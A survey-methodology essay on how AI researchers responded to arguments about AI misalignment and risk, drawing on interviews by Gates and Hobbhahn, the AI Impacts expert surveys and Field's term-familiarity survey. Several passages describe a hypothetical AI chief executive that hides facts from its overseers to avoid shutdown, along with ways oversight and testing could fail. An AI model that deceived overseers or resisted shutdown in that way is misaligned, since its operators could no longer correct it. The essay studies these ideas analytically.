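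Researchers who accepted the arguments usually thought very general AI would arrive at some point. This makes sense, since an argument about what highly intelligent systems would do is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks nobody will ever build one. Many who expected very general AI still rejected at least one of the arguments.

### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Informal evidence from Europe agrees with much of this. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations over several years, mostly with PhD students. Hobbhahn was a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, and his conversations ranged from short chats to talks and poster sessions at meetings of machine learning students. He wanted more people to take AI safety seriously, kept no systematic record of answers, and often met people who had chosen to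 stop at a poster titled "AI safety introduction". His account can't be used to estimate percentages, but it describes what people misunderstood.

Many thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Most had not heard the arguments for why a system might end up with the wrong goals, and at first found them far-fetched compared with deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance. Hobbhahn advised others to assume their listeners had never heard of alignment. This fits Gates's finding that most interviewees had heard of AI safety but fewer than half had heard of alignment, and suggests that confusion over "AI safety" was not limited to researchers in the United States.

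The two accounts also agree about willingness to work on the problem. Many of Hobbhahn's listeners asked how they could contribute, but they rarely changed what they did. They worried about publishing and about their standing with colleagues. Some preferred to relabel their existing research as safety work, which Hobbhahn admitted he had done too. Like Gates, he found that people wanted a concrete problem close to their current research.

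Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, whereas Gates found almost no effect of age and more sympathy among researchers with a higher h-index. Neither spoke to many professors, and Hobbhahn warned that his impression rested on a handful of conversations. He suggested that senior researchers were more dismissive because they had built their status on their current fields and had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. They may also have found it easier to dismiss a PhD student.

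## What researchers said when the argument was put to them

Gates introduced both arguments by asking each interviewee to imagine an AI chief executive that can plan many steps ahead and predict how people will react to it. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects.

Gates then pointed out that engineers struggle to turn human values and intentions into mathematical formulas that a system can optimise, and that they might continue to struggle. This led to the question about systems that "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended".

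Gates continued the story to introduce the argument about instrumental incentives. People must approve the AI's big plans, and they want a one-page memo on each. The AI notices that people shut it down if the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves those facts out. Gates stressed that nobody had built a wish to survive into this system, and then asked the question about avoiding shutdown.

Each question combines two judgements, whether systems will behave in this way and whether that is dangerous. A researcher might think it obvious that no system will do *exactly* what its designers intended, since no software does, and still see no great danger in that. They could answer "valid" or "invalid", depending on which half of the question they had in mind.

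### How many researchers accepted each argument

Shermohammed counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation, even if they also called it invalid.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Never called it valid | 40 (42%) | 36 (40%) |
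| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Called it both valid and invalid | At least 18 | At least 15 |

The last row follows from the others. On alignment, 55 people said "valid" and 58 said "invalid". That is 113 verdicts from 95 people, so at least 18 gave both.

Whether a majority accepted each argument depends on the counting rule. Under Shermohammed's rule, a majority did. If acceptance means calling an argument valid and never calling it invalid, at most 37 of 95 people (39%) accepted the alignment argument and at most 40 of 91 (44%) accepted the instrumental incentives argument. *Interviews* fairly describes the researchers as "pretty split" on both.

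Researchers resisted the alignment argument slightly more, but the gap is two percentage points on one measure and five on the other, and chance could easily produce either in a sample this small. The similar results are a little surprising, because many engineers have seen a program exploit a badly chosen reward, but few in 2022 would have seen one try to avoid shutdown. The memo story may have made the second argument easier to picture, and people had already spent several minutes on the first.

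Many people accepted one argument but not the other. Of the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments. Given the overall acceptance rates, about 35% would have done so if the two judgements were unrelated, so the correlation between them was weak.

Opinion also varied between research areas, here taken from people's websites and Google Scholar profiles.

| Research area | People | Never accepted alignment | Never accepted instrumental incentives |
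| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related areas | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |

Computer vision researchers were among the most sceptical of both arguments. They were also more likely than others to think that very general AI would never arrive, which may explain part of their scepticism. The figures for deep learning researchers depend on how people are classified. When Shermohammed instead grouped people by how they had described their work to Gates, only about ten counted as deep learning researchers, and 55% of them never accepted the alignment argument.

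The records don't show directly who was hearing the arguments for the first time, because Gates asked only about the terms. At least six people had probably met some version of the arguments, since they mentioned paperclips, which feature in a well-known thought experiment where an AI uses up the world's resources making them. The best available proxy for hearing the arguments for the first time is never having heard of AI alignment. People who hadn't heard of it were only slightly less likely than the others to accept the alignment argument.

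### General AI is too far off

Sceptical researchers gave many reasons, and Severin Field later built a 2024 questionnaire around similar objections. One reason was that general AI is too distant to worry about. At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 researchers said it would arrive eventually. Of those 73, about a third expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). Of all 97, 22% thought it would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

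An anonymous computational neuroscientist told Gates in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", meaning that progress looks the same at first whether it will soon level off or continue. Ten good years of deep learning therefore can't show which will happen. The neuroscientist added that every small advance takes a lot of work, and that failure at any one step could limit what current methods achieve.

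Gates replied that OpenAI and DeepMind had already got surprising results by making models larger, and that work on AI would survive a slump because it is so valuable. People who worry about AI risk often add that preparing for general AI may take decades. These points don't show that safety research on existing systems would be useful for a general AI built on principles nobody has discovered yet. The researchers were discussing systems of the GPT-3 generation, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what they would say now.

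Researchers' expectations of when general AI would arrive seem to have affected their willingness to act more than their view of the argument. Those who expected it in more than 200 years were more likely to accept the alignment argument than those who expected it in 50 to 200 years, but they were about as uninterested in working on the problem as those who thought it would never come. Only about nine people were in the group that expected it in more than 200 years, so this result is only suggestive.

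### AI systems have only the goals that engineers give them

Researchers who rejected the argument about instrumental incentives most often said that nobody would give a system an objective function, the formula that scores how well it is doing, that produced such incentives. Some researchers rejected the alignment argument for the same reason. "It's very dependent on the objective function that you select for the system," said the neuroscientist, who thought it ridiculous to have an AI chief executive maximise profit when it could maximise people's happiness.

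Critics can reasonably argue that engineers choose what to reward, and can reward a system for deferring to people. Engineers can also leave the system unsure of its goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did with the robot in the off-switch game. A system that learns from rewards may also end up with a loose collection of habits instead of a single goal that it pursues everywhere, in which case it would have no overall plan for a shutdown to disrupt.

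The usual reply is that an AI with a kinder goal would still have the incentive. An AI trying to make people happy can't do so once they switch it off, so it has the same reason as a profit-maximiser to leave facts out of its memo. Engineers could add a rule about accepting shutdown, but writing that rule without loopholes is itself the alignment problem.

This answers the neuroscientist's suggestion about happiness well but the point about habits less well, because Gates assumes in the story that training produces a system with one goal and long-range plans for reaching it.

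### People can switch it off

The second most common reason for rejecting the argument about instrumental incentives was that humans, or other AI systems, would monitor the system. Operators own the computers and control the power supply. They can read the system's logs, restrict its permissions and use a second AI to look for problems, so they don't have to trust what it says about itself. A system trying to stay on would have to get past all these controls.

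Gates's memo story already contains a reply. The people in it have a working off switch and are willing to use it. But they decide when to use it based on information the AI supplies, so the switch is little help if that information gives them no reason to press it.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the checks are independent. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses one harmful plan in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same memo, they miss the same plans, and one in ten gets through. The story therefore shows how oversight can fail when everyone depends on one source, but not that a company with several separate sources would lose control, or how capable a system would have to be to deceive them all.

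### Testing would catch the fault before release

*Interviews* lists five common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument, one of which is that people will test AI systems, notice the problems and add safeguards before using them in the real world. A researcher who says this has usually accepted that the problems will occur, and doubts only that they are dangerous. Engineers deal with most technology this way. They try a machine on a small scale, release it in stages, and generally find that if it works in one place it works in another.

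However, testers can only check the situations they think of. The neuroscientist, while discussing a different question, mentioned that image recognition systems can give very strange answers after someone makes small changes to a picture. There is also a reason a more capable system might behave well only until its developers release it, if it can recognise a test and has a goal they would want to change.

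These points show that a fault could survive testing, but not that it would be catastrophic, since developers often repair faults after release. The main disagreement is over whether they could still repair a system that had a reason to prevent it, so anyone who doubts the argument about instrumental incentives will probably not be persuaded.

### Developers will make AI safe enough anyway

Some researchers expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, although the people tagging the transcripts put quite varied answers under this heading. The idea is plausible because few customers will pay for an AI that ignores their instructions, so companies have to make progress on alignment to sell anything. But they have less commercial reason to fix faults that customers can't see. For example, an AI that wins approval for its plans by leaving out awkward facts might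 look like an excellent product for years.

Other researchers said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, a reply Gates had somewhat invited by using the word "exactly" in the question. Others said that humans have alignment problems too. Employers hire people whose goals differ from their own, and they cope through contracts, audits and courts. If societies can survive this, perhaps they can also survive misaligned machines.

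The standard answer is that contracts and courts work because no one person can outwit or overpower everyone else. That is true of people, but it leaves open how far beyond human ability a system would have to be before such institutions stopped working. Someone who expects many AI systems of roughly equal strength to check one another can reasonably think the comparison with humans still holds.

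### Misuse by people is the greater danger

Seventeen researchers said they were more concerned about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 said other large-scale risks were more dangerous. These numbers are minimums, because Gates did not ask everyone to compare the risks. The neuroscientist feared that governments and armies would use AI to "kill or harm or disenfranchise large numbers of people in an automated way", and thought society was much more likely to collapse because of climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war than because of AI.

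Researchers have strong reason to pay attention to misuse, because it already happens and doesn't depend on anyone building general AI. But that doesn't make either of Gates's arguments invalid. A person can, without contradiction, rank misuse first and still think that a capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the deep learning pioneer Bengio counts misuse among the many risks of the race to build human-level AI. He argues that extinction would be so catastrophic that it needs special attention, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. He adds that severe threats to democracy and human rights also deserve more attention than they get.

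Few people would object to that, but it doesn't help a researcher decide how to divide their time between the two problems. Progress on one may not help with the other. For example, an AI that did exactly what its operator intended would be very useful to an oppressive government.

### One interview from start to finish

*Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* records a conversation of about 39 minutes between Gates and the neuroscientist. It shows how much of a researcher's view a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" can leave out.

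At the start of the interview, the neuroscientist expected AI to transform technology over the next 50 years without changing how kind or cruel people are to one another. The neuroscientist thought general AI was at least 50 years away and would probably need hardware that works more like neurons, as well as systems that learn while acting in the world. The neuroscientist saw a more fundamental problem in that nobody understood what neural networks had learned, and few people had a reason to find out, since companies paid for small gains in performance and most conference papers only compared their scores with competitors' scores.

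Gates suggested that OpenAI and DeepMind might keep advancing without such understanding. The neuroscientist agreed that this was possible and that the two labs' results were extremely impressive, but remained sceptical, suggesting a few minutes later that the field might be stuck in ten years' time.

The neuroscientist's first response to the alignment argument was "Oh, I completely agree," but for mostly political reasons. The neuroscientist doubted that a society or even a company could ever agree on an AI's objective, and pointed out that corporations and governments already abuse people. Gates replied that it might be difficult to align an AI with even one person. The neuroscientist agreed with this too, and now gave a more technical reason, closer to Gates's: a large system that nobody understands, working from limited human feedback, could cause a very long list of problems.

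The neuroscientist's answer on instrumental incentives was much less clear. They objected to profit as a goal but allowed that a great deal could go wrong anyway, and compared the story to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, in which simple rules have terrible results in complicated situations. They concluded, "I certainly wouldn't do this," but didn't say whether such a system would try to avoid shutdown. Someone tagging the transcript could reasonably have recorded "invalid", because the neuroscientist blamed the choice of objective, or "valid", because they expected serious trouble.

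Gates asked about the terms only afterwards. The neuroscientist had heard of AI safety, and described it as algorithms or protocols for making sure a system behaves safely and does what it is supposed to do. They had not heard of "AI alignment", so the interview may well have been their first exposure to the core risk case.

Gates explained the term and repeated the argument, adding that a good enough planner would seek resources and power, and that some people considered this an existential risk. Gates also said that a system fooled by an altered picture is a bit different from one that works against its operators. The neuroscientist replied that the pictures were only meant to show how easily things go wrong, and that failures would be "much, much, much worse" in a general AI dealing with people over long periods. This was the strongest statement of concern so far in the conversation, but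 it was about how bad a failure would be. The neuroscientist never addressed the claim that the system would resist correction.

Gates finally asked what would lead the neuroscientist to work on the problem. The neuroscientist said it would take evidence that AI was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years, or that their own research was contributing to one. They thought researchers who understood these algorithms had a duty to act if such problems appeared, but for now they saw the work as "something to get to eventually".

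The neuroscientist enjoyed the interview and reported no particular change of mind. Their views on timing and priorities do seem unchanged, but their view of alignment may have shifted. They began by worrying about who would choose an AI's goals and ended by worrying more about what a poorly understood general AI might do.

### How the interviewer could shape the answers

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. At the end of the conversation, Gates told the neuroscientist about belonging to the AI alignment community, and in June 2022 Gates gave a talk arguing that AI poses an existential risk. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are to discussion, regardless of the arguments' merits. Gates thought that being friendly, knowing AI well and having a position at Stanford had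 probably helped.

Gates recalled that the response rate was very low, usually under 5% for conference authors, and thought this had favoured friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. Such people may be more willing than most to tell a pleasant interviewer that an argument has some merit.

Practice gave Gates a further advantage. By late March, Gates must have heard the common objections dozens of times and had replies ready, while most interviewees heard each reply once and had to respond on the spot. A researcher may have run out of objections because the argument was sound, or because Gates had more practice arguing it.

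This matters for the headline figures because Shermohammed's rule counts a single moment of agreement as acceptance. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, and the totals don't show which they said first. Suppose the number was exactly 18. If all 18 objected first and changed their minds after Gates replied, only 37 of the 95 people (39%) accepted the argument before Gates argued back. If all 18 agreed first and then found a flaw, 55 (58%) accepted it at the start and 37 at the end.

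There is some evidence that researchers changed their minds on another question, whether general AI would ever arrive. Thirty said at some point that it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years and two said within 50 years. In the four of these transcripts that were checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which is consistent with Gates having persuaded them.

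Gates's own remarks could also make people less inclined to act. After the neuroscientist said that computational neuroscience wasn't contributing to the danger, Gates agreed, added that the danger would not come in the next couple of years, and admitted to not working on technical safety either. These remarks were honest and kind, and each gave the neuroscientist another reason to carry on as before. Without them, the neuroscientist's answer might have been a little less settled.

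Arguing back uncovers misunderstandings that a questionnaire can miss. A survey would have recorded the neuroscientist's complete agreement on alignment without revealing that the agreement was mainly about politics. Gates could also have measured the effect of arguing by asking for and recording a verdict before replying, then asking again at the end.

A second interviewer who knew the argument well but had doubts about it, such as Ben Garfinkel, would also have helped. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, which covers instrumental convergence and other steps in the arguments, he wanted much more careful analysis of them and worried that effective altruists were signalling that people doing other valuable work should switch to AI. Someone like him could have questioned the researchers who quickly said "valid" as closely as Gates questioned those who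 said "invalid".

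## The same survey before and after ChatGPT: 2022, 2023 and 2024

Gates's interviews all took place shortly before AI risk became a public controversy. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey before and after that change, in mid-2022, October 2023 and December 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the first three waves are identical, which makes ESPAI the best record of how conference authors' opinions on AI risk have changed. It is a much poorer record of how many of them knew the core risk case, because only one question comes close to measuring that.

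### Opinion in mid-2022

The 2022 wave ran from 12 June to 3 August, a few months after Gates's interviews and about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 738 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML took part, 17% of those contacted.

Asked about long-run outcomes, the median respondent gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a 5% chance, as in 2016. The mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave this outcome at least a 10% chance.

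The team also added a direct question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly gave respondents different versions. One group of 149 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 5%. Another group of 162 estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it, and their median answer was 10%.

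Those two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The medians were the same in 2023, when 1,321 and 661 people answered, so the gap is less likely to be due to chance than it seemed with the earlier, smaller groups. A likely reason is that people can picture a catastrophe more easily when the question names its cause. The question about control is also the closest ESPAI comes to asking about the conclusion of the core risk case, and respondents read part of the argument in its wording as they answer.

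Michael and colleagues ran another survey in 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey, of people who publish on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 people took part, about 5% of the 6,323 Michael and colleagues wanted to reach.

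The 36% and ESPAI's 48% measure different things. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might or might not call it plausible. Michael and colleagues also asked only about this century, while ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes has no deadline. Neither team asked how the catastrophe would happen, so neither figure shows whether respondents knew the core case for AI risk.

Many researchers in 2022 also thought that other people's worries were based on mistakes. ESPAI repeated its 2016 question about how far concerns over future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of those who responded, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 48% answered "to a large extent".

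### ChatGPT, two public statements and the 2023 wave

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list the developments between that release and their next survey wave: GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

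Two public appeals in 2023 brought AI risk into the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Later that year the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed the statement, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes in full.

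A machine learning researcher who followed the news in 2023 almost certainly saw the claim that AI might cause human extinction. But the statement gives no reasons, so a researcher could have read it, and even signed it, without encountering the argument that a capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction.

The next wave ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. The team invited authors from six venues instead of two, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR to NeurIPS and ICML. It contacted roughly 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

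Researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. On the general version of the extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares these answers with AI models' answers to the same question, reports that the middle 90% of researchers gave answers from 0% to 70%. A third version, about the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%.

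Researchers' views of other people's concerns about AI risk also changed little. In 2023, 55% attributed these concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings, down from 59% in 2022, even though prominent members of their field had signed the extinction statement between the two surveys.

The 2023 questionnaire also included a question that came close to testing whether respondents accept instrumental convergence. It asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Grace and colleagues note that this trait is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger, and cite Carlsmith's report. However, a respondent could accept instrumental convergence and still give a low answer because they think 2043 is too early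 for systems capable enough to act on it.

### The wave of December 2024

AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives a detailed account. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%), removed those from people it had invited by mistake, and analysed the remaining 1,580.

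The median answer to the general version of the extinction question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean across the 1,489 answers to all three versions was 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Respondents still worried more about false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios involving a powerful AI with badly set goals. Higher risk estimates did not come with a general wish to slow down. Faster progress would make 34% of respondents most optimistic, and slower progress would do so for another 34%, though support for "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9% since 2023.

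Portfolio reports that the survey team warned that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were also about 21 months old when the results were published, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026.

In the table below, the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, whose article does not cover the Russell question.

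| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Does Russell's argument point at an important problem? | About two thirds: at least "moderately important" | Most: at least "very important" | 54%: at least "very important" | No figure |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
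| Extinction or disempowerment, general version (median) | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The 54% for Russell's argument in 2023 combines the 41% of respondents who called the problem "very important" and the 13% who placed it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI. But as in 2016, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They were reacting to a passage supplied by the survey, so their answers don't measure prior knowledge.

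### How much thought respondents had given to the subject

ESPAI's closest equivalent to a repeated measure of exposure is a question about how much respondents have thought about "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Each of the five answers comes with an example, which AI Impacts reproduces in its *FAQ*.

| Answer | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
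| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

In 2023, 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Grace and colleagues reported that 7.6% had thought extensively about when such machines would arrive, the subject of a companion question.

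The top answer is the least useful one for judging whether ChatGPT and the public statements spread awareness. Few people develop "a particular interest" in something because it has been in the news, but news could easily move people from "very little" to "a little" or "a moderate amount". Detecting that shift would require the shares for the lower answers in both 2022 and 2023. In the main text of their paper, Grace and colleagues report only the top answer, and only for 2023, so the published 10.3% can't show a trend. Their anonymised data is online, which should allow others to look at the rest. Even a full set of shares would need careful handling, because reading about AI and jobs also counts as thinking about the subject.

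According to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. So some people who could not remember ever thinking about the subject still estimated the probability of human extinction. Some of them had also just read a list of possible dangers, including a powerful AI with the wrong goals, because half of the respondents saw that list and the extinction question came near the end.

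The two groups could have the same median and still hold different views, because researchers usually answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. A group's median will be 5% whether 30% or 49% of its members say 10% or more, provided enough of the others say 5%. Respondents who had thought more about the subject did tend to give higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

### The dispute over method

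In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey behind those reports. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, answered common objections in the *FAQ* of October 2025. Her replies mostly concern the 2023 wave.

Critics say the response rate was low. Grace replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, and that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% from a similar population in 2025. That's true, but a normal response rate doesn't make a sample representative. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. If 85% of the people invited didn't respond, the share of all those invited who would put the risk that high could in principle be anything from 7% to 92%.

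Grace's better evidence is about who didn't respond and when they dropped out. In 2023, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only three pages before they had to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates, so a sample that included them in proportion might have been more worried. These checks make a very large bias less likely, but they don't rule out bias.

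Another objection is that the organisers are known for their work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Sceptics might recognise the names and ignore the email, while people in the AI safety community might be keen to reply. Grace grants that people from that community are probably over-represented, and recalls that a few people wrote to make sure colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

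Grace tried different combinations of logos in 2022, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and 8–9% of people responded to each before reminders. Similar response rates don't rule out bias. If a MIRI logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the results would be biased. She calls the comparison informal because she was varying other parts of the email at the same time.

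Her strongest reply is that the median was 5% even among people who had thought little about the subject, who are unlikely to know the organisers. She also treats the 10.3% who chose "a great deal" as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. Together these points are convincing evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% median. They don't rule out a milder bias, in which people who enjoy speculating about the future of AI reply more often than people who find it silly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, suggests that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

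Framing is a more serious problem, and Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions among the survey's real weaknesses. The puzzling answers about control are one example. Another is that the 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, and it is hard to see why the two dates should be almost seventy years apart.

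The exact size of the risk estimates is similarly doubtful. In research by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Someone who types 5% may mean only "unlikely". Grace answers that a person who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many other respondents gave 10% or much more, which would be an odd way to express a tiny chance. This is a good reason to think that most respondents take the possibility seriously, but not to treat 5% as a precise measurement. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates.

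The respondents give a single probability for either extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control, and Grace says it isn't clear how much of it belongs to extinction. The newspaper phrase "a 5% chance of wiping out humanity" therefore overstates what they were asked to estimate.

Finally, the move from two venues to six could have changed the results by changing the population. But 58% of respondents in 2023 had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the change can be ignored for most purposes.

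### Which changes since 2022 hold up

The clearest change is that researchers expect very capable AI sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in 2023 and, as Portfolio reports, to 2042 in 2024. The way the question is framed affects the dates researchers give, but not the direction of the change. In 2023 respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Even 34 years was less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The forecast for when all occupations could be automated also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

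Several of Gates's interviewees had set aside the core risk case because they thought general AI was too distant. After this shift in expected dates, fewer researchers could have said so with the same confidence by late 2023. But the median answers to both extinction questions that the team had asked in 2022 were the same a year later.

Support for safety research also rose, but mostly before ChatGPT. The share of respondents who wanted it given higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, a difference nearly four times its standard error. Both surveys used the same definition and examples. Zhang and colleagues lacked this comparison in 2019, and it shows that opinion had moved, whatever effect their new wording had. After 2022 the share rose by two points in each wave. The first of those increases could easily be due to chance, because the 2022 figure comes from only 263 people.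 In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference to the answers.

On the question about long-run outcomes, by contrast, concern seems to have fallen after ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The drop in the share is over four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

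People leaving the survey early could better explain the drop. Grace rightly says that dropouts can hardly have affected the 2023 results, because 95% of respondents finished, but in 2022 only 73% did. Of the 738 people who started the 2022 survey, 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes, and about 268 of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If the 179 who didn't answer would all have given it less than 10%, the true share in 2022 was 268 of 738, or 36%, and there was no drop. That assumption is extreme, but a weaker version would still remove much of the drop. A year of alarming headlines did not visibly increase the estimates.

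A small shift in answers was enough to raise the median extinction estimate from 5% to 10% in 2024, because people answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the question combined, about 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 and 51% did in 2024. Once more than half gave 10% or higher, the median moved from 5% to 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two points on the general version.

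The increase from 47% to 51% is nearly three times its standard error, so it probably isn't sampling noise. It could still be non-response bias, because the response rate fell by a third between the two waves. Out of every 1,000 people invited in 2023, about 150 replied, and about 70 of those saw a risk of at least 10%. In 2024 about 100 replied, and 51 of those did. If opinion in the field had not changed, replies would have had to fall by 27% among the more worried researchers and by 39% among the rest. A difference of that size is plausible, because after two years of public argument about AI risk, an email about "the future of AI progress" may no longer have seemed so neutral.

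## Familiarity term by term: Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

ESPAI's question about smarter-than-human machines is so broad that a researcher can answer "a great deal" without knowing any step of the core argument for AI risk. Severin Field instead asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular terms from the AI safety literature. He ran the survey in 2024 during the ERA fellowship, a summer research programme in Cambridge that funded his work, and posted the results as a preprint in early 2025.

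Field's results show that at least 37% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. Field wrote in his abstract that only 21% had, and people usually cite the survey for that figure.

### Who answered

Field emailed about 1,090 people and estimated a response rate of roughly 10%. He called this estimate uncertain because he could calculate the rate only for people who had learned of the survey by email.

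Participants needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year in a relevant job. This is a lower bar than having published a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, so Field's experts are a different population from Gates's interviewees or the ESPAI respondents. Even the academics, the most experienced group, had a median of only about five years in machine learning.

Ten of the participants (about 9%) were AI safety researchers, mostly from the same fellowship, and in a survey of this size they can make a large difference to the results.

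Participants rated their familiarity with the terms, said how far they agreed with a series of statements, read a short text and then rated statements again. Only 87 of the 111 continued past the text. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 95% reached the end, and AI Impacts could show that the median risk estimate would still be 5% if everyone who left had been among the least concerned. Field lost 22% of his participants, so he can't give the same assurance about the last part of his survey. The losses matter less for the familiarity ratings because, according to the consent form, those questions came before the text.

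### How well participants knew the terms

The scale had five points: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well.

| Term | Meaning | Know it well or a fair amount | Never or only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | The challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% | At most 53% |
| Scalable oversight | Methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
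| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | At most 92% |

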